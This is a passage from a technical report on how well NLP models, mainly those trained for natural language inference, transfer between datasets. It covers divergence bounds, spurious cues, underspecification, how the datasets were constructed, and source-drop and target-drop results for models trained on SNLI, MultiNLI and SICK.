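For NLI the evidence is less encouraging. Calderon and colleagues compared word frequencies across the domains of their seven tasks and correlated the divergence with both kinds of drop. These are the averages for fine-tuned models on four of the tasks:

| Task | Correlation with source drop | Correlation with target drop |
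|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Aspect-based opinion | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| NLI | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Question answering | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The five MultiNLI genres had the most dissimilar vocabularies of any task in the study, yet the performance drops between them were small and had little to do with how much the vocabularies differed. For prompted models, no task showed a correlation above 0.26 between vocabulary dissimilarity and performance drop.

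Divergence predicts the target drop better than the source drop, even though the theorem limits the source drop. The likely reason is λ. If a target dataset is hard for every classifier, λ is large however similar the inputs are, so the in-domain difference affects the source drop in a way that comparing unlabelled text cannot detect.

Predictions of the performance drop are more accurate when labelled data from several other domains is already available. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, used 23 kinds of review to fit a line relating divergence to the observed drop, then used the line to predict the drop for a new kind. With their best measure, predictions were off by 2.15 points on average, compared with 5.2 for always guessing the mean drop.

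They also showed that the method breaks easily. They put one tag at the start of every source review and a different tag at the start of every target review. The tags were unrelated to sentiment but made the two sets trivial to tell apart. The standard divergence measure rose to its maximum for every pair, and its predictions became no better than guessing the mean. Predictions from a measure based on the model's drop in confidence still came within 2.81 points. Two NLI datasets could differ similarly in punctuation or typical sentence length. A classifier trained to tell them apart would then give a large divergence, but a model's accuracy would not necessarily fall.

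### How learning dataset A well can cause failure on dataset B

A small example shows what the divergence leaves out. Suppose that a task has two equally common labels, and that a classifier can detect two signals in each input. One is a cue that dataset A's writers left behind, such as a negation in the hypothesis. It points to the right label in 90% of A's examples but only 50% of B's, which is no better than a coin. The other is a real feature of the task, such as a rough comparison of the premise with the hypothesis, and it points to the right label 80% of the time in both. The signals are independent given the label, so their probabilities multiply:

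| Cue | Feature | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72% | 40% |
| Right | Wrong | 18% | 10% |
| Wrong | Right | 8% | 40% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 10% |

When the two signals agree, the best prediction is the one they share. When they disagree in A, the cue is right in 18 cases out of 26, or 69%. The best classifier for A therefore always follows the cue and ignores the feature. It scores 90% on A and 50% on B, while a classifier that uses only the feature scores 80% on both.

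Suppose the cue is right in A with probability c and the feature with probability f. When they disagree, the best classifier for A follows the cue if c(1 − f) > (1 − c)f, which simplifies to c > f. If the feature is right 80% of the time and the cue 81%, that classifier follows the cue and scores 81% on A and 50% on B. If the cue's accuracy in A drops to 79%, the best classifier follows the feature instead and scores 80% on both. The two-point drop therefore lowers the in-domain score by one point and raises the cross-dataset score by 30.

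The model fails on B even though it learned correctly from A. More examples from A, or a better training method, would bring it closer to the best classifier for A and so make its failure on B more certain. The labellers may have used the same rule for both datasets. Someone who read each text in full could label both correctly, but the classifier has only two signals available, and one of them no longer matches the label in B.

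*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and cites a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so the best program for those photographs had to use it. But a program meant to help make the diagnosis will be given photographs of skin that no doctor has marked yet.

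The Ben-David bound holds in the toy case, but it is lower for the classifier that does worse on B. The two signals disagree in 26% of A and 50% of B, so ½ d(S, T) is 0.24. The best joint classifier uses the feature and has an error of 0.20 on each dataset, so λ is 0.40. For the classifier that follows the cue, the bound on B's error is 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.74, and the true error is 0.50. For the classifier that uses the feature, the bound is 0.84 and the true error is 0.20. The divergence and λ are the same for every classifier in H, so the classifier with the lower in-domain error always has the lower bound.

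### The ceiling from concept shift

In the toy case, a model that read more carefully could in principle score 100% on both datasets, but under concept shift that may be impossible. Suppose two datasets contain the same inputs in the same proportions, but their labellers followed different rules and disagreed on 10% of the inputs, as could happen with pairs like the one about the two boats. A model gives one answer to each input, so it must be wrong on each disputed input in at least one dataset. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least 10 percentage points. It can score 100% on one dataset and 90% on the other, or 95% on both, but it cannot score above 95% on both.

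In the theorem, this ceiling is part of λ, which is at least 0.10 here even though the divergence between the inputs is zero. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise says that, under bounds of this type, removing the divergence may not be enough for transfer to succeed.

Real datasets have few identical inputs in common, so the argument applies to them less strictly. If a model trained on both datasets could distinguish sentences from one and the other, it might apply a different rule to each, and the ceiling would no longer apply.

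### Underspecification

Now suppose the cue in A is right 80% of the time, exactly as often as the feature. A model then scores 80% on A whether it follows the cue, follows the feature, or tosses a coin when they disagree. On B, these three policies score 50%, 80% and 65%. Nothing in A favors one policy over the others, so which one the model learns depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed.

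D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can behave differently on other data. An exact tie between two signals would be rare, but near-ties are common because a large network can fit the same examples in so many ways. In a mathematical model of very wide networks, D'Amour and colleagues showed that two networks with different random starting weights can have indistinguishable in-domain errors but respond differently to a small shift in the inputs. When the shift is chosen to hurt one network, it roughly triples that network's error and barely affects the other's.

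They found the same thing in real data on a problem from genetics. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so a model that predicts eye pressure can use any one of a cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that differed in which variant stood for each cluster, and fitted them to mostly British participants in a large health study. The models did about equally well on other British participants, but varied far more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on British data was little help in finding one that transferred. (Whether the two scores rise together across models of very different quality is a separate question, with its own theory.)

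Training the same model several times helps distinguish this problem from a structural failure. If the best classifier for A has to use the cue, every well-trained model should fail on B in much the same way. If a classifier can do equally well on A without the cue, models that differ only in their random seed should get different scores on B. Researchers have tested this with 100 copies of BERT.

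### What only labels can settle

Rosenfeld and Garg state that nobody can bound a model's error under distribution shift without making assumptions. The toy case shows why. In B, the cue is right 50% of the time and the feature 80%. A third dataset, C, could have these figures swapped, with all four combinations of the two signals equally common in both B and C. A classifier that detects only these signals could not distinguish the unlabelled text of B from that of C, and any divergence from A that it could measure would be the same for both. Yet the classifier that follows the cue would score 50% on B and 80% on C.

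A few dozen labelled examples would probably be enough to tell B from C, because when the feature and the cue disagree, the feature is right four times out of five in B and the cue is right four times out of five in C.

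## Why independent datasets for the same task are scarce

To measure both drops in both directions, researchers need two datasets that are each large enough to train on, that different people made from different text by different procedures, and whose labels mean the same thing. Very few pairs of natural language inference (NLI) datasets come close to meeting these requirements, even though one benchmark alone gathered 14 NLI datasets. Many NLI datasets are small test sets, and many of the larger ones borrow text, instructions or trained models from SNLI and MultiNLI.

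Independent datasets are scarcer for tasks other than NLI. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested models on eight NLI datasets and no other task because, they said, other tasks lack dedicated test sets.

### Why people have to write the examples

For some tasks, labelled examples already exist. Product reviews usually come with star ratings, so researchers can download them as labelled sentiment data. Nothing similar exists for NLI. People rarely follow a sentence with one that it entails, because the second would be redundant, and they try not to contradict themselves. Two sentences picked at random are nearly always unrelated.

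Before 2015, the main source of NLI data was a series of competitions called Recognizing Textual Entailment, whose hand-labelled datasets had fewer than a thousand examples each. Bowman and colleagues considered this too few to train a neural network, so they paid about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write SNLI's hypotheses. The premises came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that other workers had written for some 30,000 photographs. A worker saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three more: one that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each new sentence therefore came with its label, and the three labels were equally common. For a tenth of the pairs, four other workers also chose a label. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs,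 and all five agreed for 58%.

Williams and colleagues applied the same procedure to more varied text to make MultiNLI. Nine of its ten genres come from the Open American National Corpus, which includes government reports, travel guides and telephone conversations. The tenth is fiction. Workers now wrote sentences that were definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect about "the situation or event in the line". The 387 workers came from an organised group on a different platform. But Bowman helped to design both datasets, and Williams and colleagues modelled their list of frequently asked questions on one that SNLI's makers supplied. *Lost in Inference* (2024), which tests large language models on NLI, describes the two datasets' procedures for writing and checking pairs as similar.

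Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014), in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, built SICK for a different purpose, to test models that build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words. They therefore included many grammatical constructions such as negation, and left out idioms, names and telegraphic language, which such models weren't meant to handle. The sentences started as descriptions of photographs and videos. Workers labelled each pair of sentences for entailment and rated how closely the two were related on a five-point scale. Bowman and colleagues noted that the partly automatic construction had left some spurious patterns in the data.

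| | SNLI | MultiNLI | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 570,152 | about 433,000 | 9,840 |
| Training pairs | 550,152 | 392,702 | about 4,500 |
| Source text | Photo captions | Nine genres of American English, plus fiction | Photo captions and video descriptions |
| Origin of the pairs | Workers wrote a hypothesis for each label | Workers wrote a hypothesis for each label | Partly automatic construction, then labelling by workers |

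Of these datasets, only SNLI and MultiNLI are large enough to serve as source datasets for most models of the time, and they were made using the same procedure. SICK was made differently, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis thought it was too small to train on and used it only for testing. BERT's source drop from SNLI to SICK was 33.5 points, but the target drop can't be calculated because their experiment has no in-domain score for SICK.

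### Different meanings for the same labels

SNLI and SICK are both largely about everyday scenes in photographs, so their text is fairly similar, but their labels are less similar. SNLI's workers had a single photographed scene in mind, whereas SICK's labellers judged pairs of ready-made sentences. For example, SICK labels "two dogs are walking slowly through a park" and "two dogs are running quickly through a park" as neutral, which is right if the sentences may describe different dogs. Under SNLI's convention, the pair is a contradiction because the same dogs can't do both at once.

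SICK doesn't follow the opposite convention consistently either. The errors that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis print include two pairs whose sentences describe different people doing the same thing. In one pair, a cowboy rides round a barrel in one sentence and a cowgirl does in the other, and the label is neutral. In the other pair, a blond child and a dark-haired child go down a slide, and the label is contradiction. A rule about whether the sentences refer to one event would give both pairs the same label, so a model could not get all of SICK right just by switching from SNLI's convention to a stricter one.

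Datasets converted from another task fit the definitions even more loosely. *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) tested models on eight existing NLI datasets or collections. Researchers had converted four of them from question answering, fact verification or a test of what pronouns refer to. In QNLI, which comes from question answering, the hypothesis is a question, and the premise "entails" it by answering it. By the ordinary definition, nothing can entail a question, because a question is neither true nor false. Five of the eight have only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so they can't be used to test whether a model distinguishes neutral pairs from contradictions.

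Adversarial NLI (ANLI) has all three labels, but its makers asked workers to write examples that existing models would get wrong. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 58% of its examples require outside knowledge or additional facts, and argue that using such knowledge is a separate ability from judging entailment. A low score on ANLI could therefore mean that a model lacks outside knowledge.

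### What later datasets take from SNLI and MultiNLI

Many later datasets reuse parts of the two large ones:

| Dataset | What it takes from SNLI or MultiNLI |
|---|---|
| Breaking NLI | Premises from SNLI's training set |
| SNLI-hard, MultiNLI-hard | Test examples that a model failed when it saw only the hypothesis |
| SNLI-CAD | SNLI examples with small edits that change the label |
| ANLI | The writing procedure, and models trained on both datasets for the workers to beat |
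| WANLI | MultiNLI examples for a language model to imitate |
| GNLI | A language model trained on MultiNLI to write hypotheses and labels |

This kind of borrowing can make a cross-dataset test too easy. In the previous section's two-signal example, if dataset B's workers had followed A's instructions and fallen into the same habit, such as writing contradictions by adding "not", the classifier that relied on that cue would have kept much of its score. SNLI and MultiNLI both contain annotation artefacts, so a small drop in score between them is weaker evidence that a model has learned the task than the same drop between unrelated datasets.

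Borrowing can also make a test too hard. ANLI's workers looked for weaknesses in particular models, most of which were trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. A model of the same kind trained on the same data will do worse on ANLI than on examples not chosen for difficulty.

### Two attempts at a better procedure

In 2020, two teams tried to improve on the procedure used to create SNLI and MultiNLI. Bowman, who had helped design that procedure, was on both teams. Either team could have found a new way to make large NLI datasets, which would have allowed for more independent ones.

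Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, compared five ways of writing examples, collecting 8,500 training examples with each from a pool of 19 professional annotators. The baseline copied MultiNLI's procedure. In the "paragraph" version, annotators saw a whole paragraph as the premise. In two others, they edited prefilled text, which was either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence found by search. In the "contrast" version, they wrote one sentence that was true of the premise but not of a similar second sentence, and one that was false only of the premise. The contrast version produced no neutral pairs.

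The team then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each dataset. They tested a version that saw only the hypothesis on the dataset's own validation examples, where a high score means more artefacts, and tested the normal version on MultiNLI. Their main interest was whether the data helped with other tasks, so they fine-tuned each NLI model again on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and averaged the scores.

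| Procedure | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Accuracy on MultiNLI | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.9 | 81.5 | 72.2 |
| Paragraph | 48.3 | 78.2 | 70.3 |
| Edit the premise | 40.4 | 79.8 | 69.6 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1 | 82.6 | 70.3 |
| Contrast | two labels only | two labels only | 69.2 |

All five datasets raised the SuperGLUE average above the 67.3 reached without NLI training, and the baseline dataset raised it most. The baseline dataset also gave the best results with XLNet, a model of a different design. Editing was meant to save time, but annotators took three to four minutes per prompt under every procedure. The new procedures did reduce artefacts, as measured by hypothesis-only scores. Bowman and colleagues concluded that writing freely produces more creative examples, which make better training data, and that some artefacts are tolerable in return.

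The result is less negative for cross-dataset testing. Data written by editing a similar sentence gave a slightly higher score on MultiNLI than the baseline did, but a lower one on a small set of examples written by experts. A dataset with fewer artefacts might also be better for testing, even if it is worse for training. The team suggested that the new procedures could help with evaluation data, but did not use them to make test sets.

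The baseline also shows how hard it is to reproduce a labelling rule. Training on 8,500 MultiNLI examples gave 87.5 on MultiNLI, so the baseline's target drop was 6.0 points, although the procedure and the amount of data were the same. The baseline's premises all came from Wikipedia, and using only one kind of text may account for about two of the six points, since training on 8,500 examples from MultiNLI's government genre alone gave 85.4. Bowman and colleagues suspected that their annotators' labels were less consistent with MultiNLI's standard, which would mean there was some concept shift between the two datasets even though their annotators followed nearly the same instructions.

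In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) tried pairing sentences automatically and paying people only to label the pairs, not to write them. One method searched news articles or Wikipedia for sentences similar to a given one. The other used English Wikipedia sentences that an earlier project had matched by meaning with sentences in five other languages, and machine-translated the foreign sentences into English. The translation was often close to the original English sentence but not equivalent to it.

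Labelling is quicker than writing, so the team compared the methods at equal cost. At a target wage of $15 an hour, they paid 30 or 40 cents for a written hypothesis and 15 to 17.5 cents for a label. The same budget, $1,791 for news and $1,445 for Wikipedia, therefore bought about twice as many automatic pairs. These are median accuracies for RoBERTa-large over ten training runs:

| Training data | Training pairs | Own test set | MultiNLI | Average of nine test sets |
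|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | 2,734 | 79.4 | 83.1 | 56.6 |
| Written, Wikipedia | 2,740 | 74.2 | 54.0 | 53.6 |
| Similar sentences, news | 6,627 | 65.8 | 79.5 | 52.8 |
| Similar sentences, Wikipedia | 6,174 | 64.9 | 64.7 | 53.8 |
| Translated, Wikipedia | 6,189 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 48.7 |

Vania and colleagues called the result clearly negative for automatic pairing. In a comparison not shown in the table, a model trained on about 2,750 MultiNLI examples scored 76.7 on the test set of similar news sentences, while the model trained on that dataset's own pairs scored 65.8. This target drop of −10.9 points suggests that the automatic pairs were poor training data even for their own test set.

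Two faults probably explain much of this. First, the search tended to find an entailed sentence only when it was almost a copy of the premise. In the news data, entailed pairs found by search shared 47% of their distinct words on average and other pairs about 22%, compared with 24% and 18% for written pairs. Word overlap therefore gave models a stronger shortcut than the writers' habits had. Second, workers agreed less often on the labels. Individual workers matched the majority label 73% of the time for news pairs found by search and 79% for written news pairs, compared with 89% in MultiNLI.

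The evidence that written hypotheses are better comes mostly from the news data, though. On Wikipedia text, similar sentences did as well on average. The score of 54.0 on MultiNLI for written Wikipedia pairs is also strange, since Bowman and colleagues got 81.5 from 8,500 pairs of the same kind. Training on fewer than 3,000 examples may have been unstable. In a test on five other tasks, the automatic pairs lowered RoBERTa's average by 3.7 to 5.3 points, but with BERT all five datasets gave about the same small gain. Vania and colleagues still advised future builders to start from MultiNLI's procedure, which would lead to more datasets built the same way.

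### Examples written by language models

Vania and colleagues also mentioned having a large language model such as GPT-3 write the pairs. They warned that the model would still need examples from a dataset written by people and might add biases that are hard to diagnose. Both warnings apply to the datasets that followed.

Liu and colleagues built WANLI with GPT-3 and crowdworkers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and selected the quarter of the examples on which its confidence in the right label had varied most during training. They grouped each of these with four similar examples and had GPT-3 write new ones on the same pattern. For example, GPT-3 used a pair about a 5% chance of being free of defects and a 95% chance of having one to write a pair in which 1% of seats were vacant and 99% were occupied. The team kept the half of the output for which the MultiNLI model's predictions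 were most uncertain. Two workers then labelled each example and could revise it. Workers revised only 3.5% of the 107,885 pairs in the finished dataset. In trials where they revised more freely, they often reintroduced the familiar artefacts.

RoBERTa-large did better on all eight other test sets when trained on WANLI than when trained on MultiNLI, which is almost four times as large. Its score rose from 78.1 to 89.3 on HANS and from 32.4 to 41.1 on ANLI. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis scored lower on WANLI (41.6%) than on a MultiNLI sample of the same size (49.6%). But WANLI has its own artefacts, since words such as "second" and "was" are associated with particular labels for no obvious reason. Only 15% of its pairs are contradictions, because GPT-3 was bad at imitating them.

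WANLI is only partly independent as a target for models trained on MultiNLI. Its text is new and people chose the final labels, but the team kept examples that confused a RoBERTa-large model trained on MultiNLI. That same model scored 64.6 on WANLI, compared with 75.4 for RoBERTa-large trained on WANLI, and some of this 10.8-point target drop comes from how the examples were selected.

GNLI, the dataset in *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models*, was produced almost entirely by language models. One Google model wrote premises in 38 domains, from recipes to legal documents. Another, which the team had tuned on MultiNLI, added a hypothesis and a label to each, for a total of 684,929 examples. The team had also tried prompting models to write whole examples without this tuning, but the quality was poor. Three of the paper's authors labelled a sample of 500 examples.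 The model's label matched theirs for 80% of the 490 examples on which at least two of them agreed, and for 90% of the 344 on which all three did. A later survey in *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) describes GNLI as having "high label precision", which is an overstatement if one label in five differs from the majority's.

The cross-dataset scores show how closely GNLI follows MultiNLI. These are for the largest T5 model, with GNLI's hand-labelled examples as its test set:

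| Trained on | MultiNLI | GNLI | ANLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 92.1 | 83.3 | 55.4 | 65.9 |
| GNLI | 91.8 | 82.7 | 57.9 | 65.4 |

The two training sets are almost interchangeable. The target drop is 0.3 points from GNLI to MultiNLI and slightly negative in reverse. GNLI's labels come from a model trained on MultiNLI, so both datasets follow nearly the same labelling rule, including any mistakes the model picked up. The pair is a reasonable test of covariate shift because the text differs so much, but it can't show whether a model would generalise to another team's idea of entailment. The new text seems to have helped elsewhere. On 11 datasets about whether a text is consistent with its source, training on GNLI instead of MultiNLI raised the largest model's average by 3.0 points and the smallest model's by 8.6.

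If the same model, or several related ones, wrote both the source and the target dataset, the datasets would probably share patterns, just as two datasets by the same workers would. For example, GPT-3 had trouble with contradictions, so any dataset it wrote in a similar way would probably have few of them, and perhaps only of a limited kind. Using models from different companies would reduce the problem, unless both had learned to label from MultiNLI. The final labels matter most, and WANLI is arguably more independent than GNLI because people assigned its labels. Newer models may be able to write good examples from a definition alone, which did not work for GNLI. But a model pretrained on text that included SNLI and MultiNLI might still imitate them.

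### Cost, licences and a few familiar datasets

Writing a large dataset by hand is expensive. At the rates Vania and colleagues paid, 433,000 hypotheses would cost between $130,000 and $173,000, before fees or checking. Many teams could afford the roughly $3,000 for 8,500 examples, but that would be a small source dataset by comparison.

Suitable text is also limited, because a team that wants to share its dataset needs the right to redistribute the premises. SNLI has the same licence as the Flickr30k captions. MultiNLI's makers chose a corpus that anyone could use and share, and added fiction that was mostly in the public domain in the United States. They used nearly every sentence in the non-technical parts of that corpus, so Bowman and colleagues turned to Wikipedia in 2020. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* attributes gaps in coverage partly to licensing,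 and notes that SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI contain no reviews, forum discussions or scientific text. GNLI covers all three, but its makers did not release it, so other researchers would have to generate their own version.

Researchers also tend to return to the same datasets. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) covers 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 on how well language models perform on unfamiliar data, and records which datasets each paper used for training and testing. Only 13 training sets, across six types of task, were used in at least four papers that tested the trained models on other data or on challenge sets. That count depends on the four-paper cutoff, and it doesn't show what share of the papers used those 13 sets.

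Pairing these training sets with test sets gave 101 combinations. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters on the training sets. For 14 pairs of datasets, at least one model scored above 90% in-domain and lost no more than three points on the other dataset. The team advised against using these pairs in further research on robustness. For most of them, even a small model met both criteria. Nearly all the pairs for claim verification and paraphrase detection were still difficult, while sentiment analysis and NLI had the least room for improvement.

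The three-point limit applies only to the source drop, so the target drop could be large. Some of the 14 pairs might therefore still be informative if researchers trained models on both datasets. Several of the NLI test sets that remained hard by the team's measure were challenge sets such as HANS and SNLI-hard. The best score on the last round of ANLI was 49.6%.

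## Natural language inference: training on one dataset and testing on another

The earliest cross-dataset tests in NLI were small. The SNLI paper reported that a simple neural network trained on SNLI performed poorly on SICK, and the MultiNLI paper included some tests of transfer between MultiNLI and SNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a larger test with six models and three datasets, and researchers still cite their result.

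### Six models and three datasets

The models date from 2017 and 2018. BiLSTM-max and HBMP turn the premise and the hypothesis into separate vectors and then compare them. ESIM also compares the words of one sentence with those of the other, and KIM adds its database of word relations to that comparison. The remaining two use pretrained language models. One is a version of ESIM that takes its word representations from ELMo, and the other is BERT.

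Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained each model on SNLI, on MultiNLI and on the two combined. Apart from the in-domain tests, this gave five pairings: SNLI to MultiNLI, MultiNLI to SNLI, and each of the three training sets to SICK. These are the accuracies for BERT and for BiLSTM-max, the simplest of the six:

| Trained on | Tested on | BiLSTM-max | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 86.1 | 90.4 |
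| SNLI | MultiNLI | 55.7 | 75.5 |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 73.1 | 84.0 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 63.8 | 80.4 |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 54.1 | 55.0 |
| Both | SNLI | 86.1 | 90.6 |
| Both | SICK | 54.5 | 59.1 |

The average source drop in accuracy was 24.9 points over all six models and five pairings. This average depends a good deal on the choice of pairings, because three of the five have SICK as the target. The average drop is 29.9 points for those three and 17.2 points for the two pairings between SNLI and MultiNLI.

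BERT transferred much better than the other models between SNLI and MultiNLI, but hardly better on SICK. Pretraining alone doesn't explain its advantage, since ESIM with ELMo, which is also pretrained, lost more points than any other model (11.1) when trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI. Adding MultiNLI to the SNLI training data raised BERT's score on SICK by only 2.2 points and left BiLSTM-max's unchanged.

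### SNLI and MultiNLI by target drop

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report only source drops. Because they trained every model on both SNLI and MultiNLI, the target drops for this pair follow by subtraction. The calculation is the reference's own:

| Model | Direction | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | SNLI to MultiNLI | 30.4 | 17.4 |
| BiLSTM-max | MultiNLI to SNLI | 9.3 | 22.3 |
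| BERT | SNLI to MultiNLI | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| BERT | MultiNLI to SNLI | 3.6 | 10.0 |

The source drop is much smaller from MultiNLI to SNLI than from SNLI to MultiNLI, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took as a sign that training on several genres helps. But the target drop from MultiNLI to SNLI is slightly larger for BERT and clearly larger for BiLSTM-max. All six models show this reversal, with target drops averaging 15.3 points from SNLI to MultiNLI and 19.1 points from MultiNLI to SNLI.

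The reversal occurs because BERT scores 6.4 points higher when trained and tested on SNLI than when trained and tested on MultiNLI. SNLI is therefore the easier test, which hides most of what a model loses by training on MultiNLI instead.

BERT's gap of 1.5 points between the two directions means little by itself, since the paper gives one score per cell and doesn't measure how much scores vary between training runs. Scores also vary between implementations. MultiNLI's creators had reported 60.7 for ESIM trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, while Talman and Chatzikyriakidis got 66.4. The gap has the same direction in six models, which makes that direction more credible but doesn't show that MultiNLI is worse training data. SNLI's training set is 40% larger, and a model trained on SNLI can learn its annotation artefacts, which raise the SNLI test score that the MultiNLI model is compared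 with. Measured by target drop, though, the results no longer give evidence that training on several genres helped.

### The drop on SICK

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained no model on SICK, so their results can't be used to calculate a target drop for it or to separate the performance lost by training on another dataset from the difficulty of SICK itself.

Later work has supplied the missing scores. Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *MorphNLI*, tested RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and SICK in both directions:

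| Trained on | Tested on SICK | Tested on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| SICK | 90.6 | 53.0 |
| MultiNLI | 56.6 | 89.9 |

The two in-domain scores are almost equal, so the source drop from MultiNLI to SICK (33.3 points) is close to the target drop (34.0 points). A model can do well on SICK after training on relatively few SICK examples. In *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Feng and Bikakis (2026) trained a language model with only 33 million parameters on 3,722 SICK pairs, and it scored 87.1. The target drop from SICK to MultiNLI (36.9 points) is harder to interpret because MultiNLI's training set is much larger.

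BERT's 56.9% on SICK is also no better than a program would score by answering "neutral" every time. The accuracies for each label that Feng and Bikakis report imply that about 57% of SICK's test pairs are neutral. The same program would score about 33% on SNLI.

BERT also often answered "contradiction" where SICK has "neutral", and SICK's narrower notion of contradiction matters here. In one pair, a young child is running outside over fallen leaves in the first sentence and lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves in the second. BERT, trained on SNLI, called this a contradiction. It was right if both sentences describe the same child at the same moment, as SNLI's workers would have assumed.

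Different labeling conventions can't explain some of BERT's other errors. It answered "neutral" for "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard", which contradict each other. It answered "contradiction" for a pair in which a man is being knocked off a horse and someone is falling off a horse. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis print nine of BERT's errors on SICK. By this report's own count, about four of those answers would be correct or defensible if the two sentences described one scene, and the other five are mistakes either way. Nine examples are far too few to show how much of the 30-point drop comes from misunderstanding and how much from disagreement over labels, but they make it likely that both contribute a good deal.

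Models that were not trained on one particular NLI dataset in this way have similar trouble. Negru and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, a large language model from 2024, and it scored 83.6 on MultiNLI but 60.4 on SICK. They examined its explanations for 20 SICK pairs and found six in which it had wrongly assumed that both sentences described the same situation. They suspect that GPT-4o learned this assumption from copies of SNLI in its pretraining data. That is possible, but the assumption is also natural when two sentences are presented side by side. SICK is a year older than SNLI, although Negru and colleagues describe it as one of the newer datasets that have removed the problem.

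Their method rewrites the premise into the hypothesis in small steps, labels each step with an ordinary NLI model and combines the labels. With RoBERTa-large trained on SICK and tested on MultiNLI, it raised the score from 53.0 to 58.3. With MultiNLI for training and SICK for testing, the score rose only from 56.6 to 57.9, which is still about what a model would get by always answering "neutral".

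### Seventy-two models trained on SNLI

Dutt, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2024) compared more recent models in *Investigating the Generalizability of Pretrained Language Models across Multiple Dimensions*, a GenBench workshop paper. They used two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, OPT and T5, and trained each model in three ways: full fine-tuning, adapters and LoRA. Adapters and LoRA leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of added ones. With three random seeds for each combination, this makes 72 models per task. The tasks were NLI, with SNLI as the training set, and question answering. Ten of the 15 test datasets are for NLI, and the 15 include the two that supplied the training data.

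Few of those ten are independent datasets for the same task. Four of them modify or select SNLI examples, for instance by translating them into Portuguese and back. HANS is a challenge set, and another test set is a relabelled part of MultiNLI. The closest to a cross-dataset test is MultiNLI itself. These are the scores after full fine-tuning on SNLI:

| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI | Source drop |
|---|---|---|---|
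| OPT, smaller | 89.6 | 71.3 | 18.3 |
| BERT-base | 90.6 | 73.5 | 17.1 |
| OPT, larger | 90.4 | 75.5 | 14.9 |
| BERT-large | 91.1 | 76.6 | 14.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.4 | 80.2 | 11.2 |
| T5-base | 89.7 | 81.4 | 8.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6 | 85.0 | 7.6 |
| T5-large | 92.1 | 87.3 | 4.8 |

The eight models' scores span 3 points on SNLI and 16 on MultiNLI. All eight trained on the same examples, so the differences on MultiNLI come mainly from the models themselves, such as their size, design and pretraining. BERT-base scores 0.9 points higher than T5-base on SNLI but 7.9 points lower on MultiNLI.

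T5's lead may come partly from earlier training on MultiNLI, one of the target datasets. The first T5 models that Google released had trained on labelled examples from several tasks, including MultiNLI, and the parameter counts that Dutt and colleagues give match those models. This earlier training could also explain why, as they note, T5 models trained with adapters or LoRA were an exception and did better on the target datasets than many models that beat them on SNLI. Those methods change few weights, so they would preserve more of what T5 had learned from MultiNLI. T5-large with LoRA scored 90.5 on SNLI and 87.5 on MultiNLI, the smallest source drop among the large models.

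Adapters and LoRA generally did worse than full fine-tuning. Dutt and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought smaller changes would make a model forget less. Larger models usually beat smaller ones of the same family and were never significantly worse.

They also ranked the 72 models on each dataset and compared the rankings, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The rankings on SNLI and on SNLI-hard, its challenge subset, correlated at 0.99, and those on SNLI and MultiNLI at 0.82. The lowest correlation, 0.67, was between two datasets that both test whether a model can combine familiar pieces of language in new ways. One uses sentences from SNLI and the other uses sentences from Wikipedia. For NLI, the source of a dataset's text predicted the ranking better than the kind of generalisation the dataset was meant to test. In question answering,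 the pattern was closer to the reverse.

High correlations are easier to get when the models differ widely, and some of these models had learned little (one OPT configuration averaged 78.1 on SNLI). The study's ranking of test types by difficulty is less reliable because it uses only the source drop, as a share of the SNLI score. The study trained no models on other NLI datasets, so it has no target drops to show how much of the difference between test types comes from their ordinary difficulty.

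### Large language models fine-tuned on SNLI

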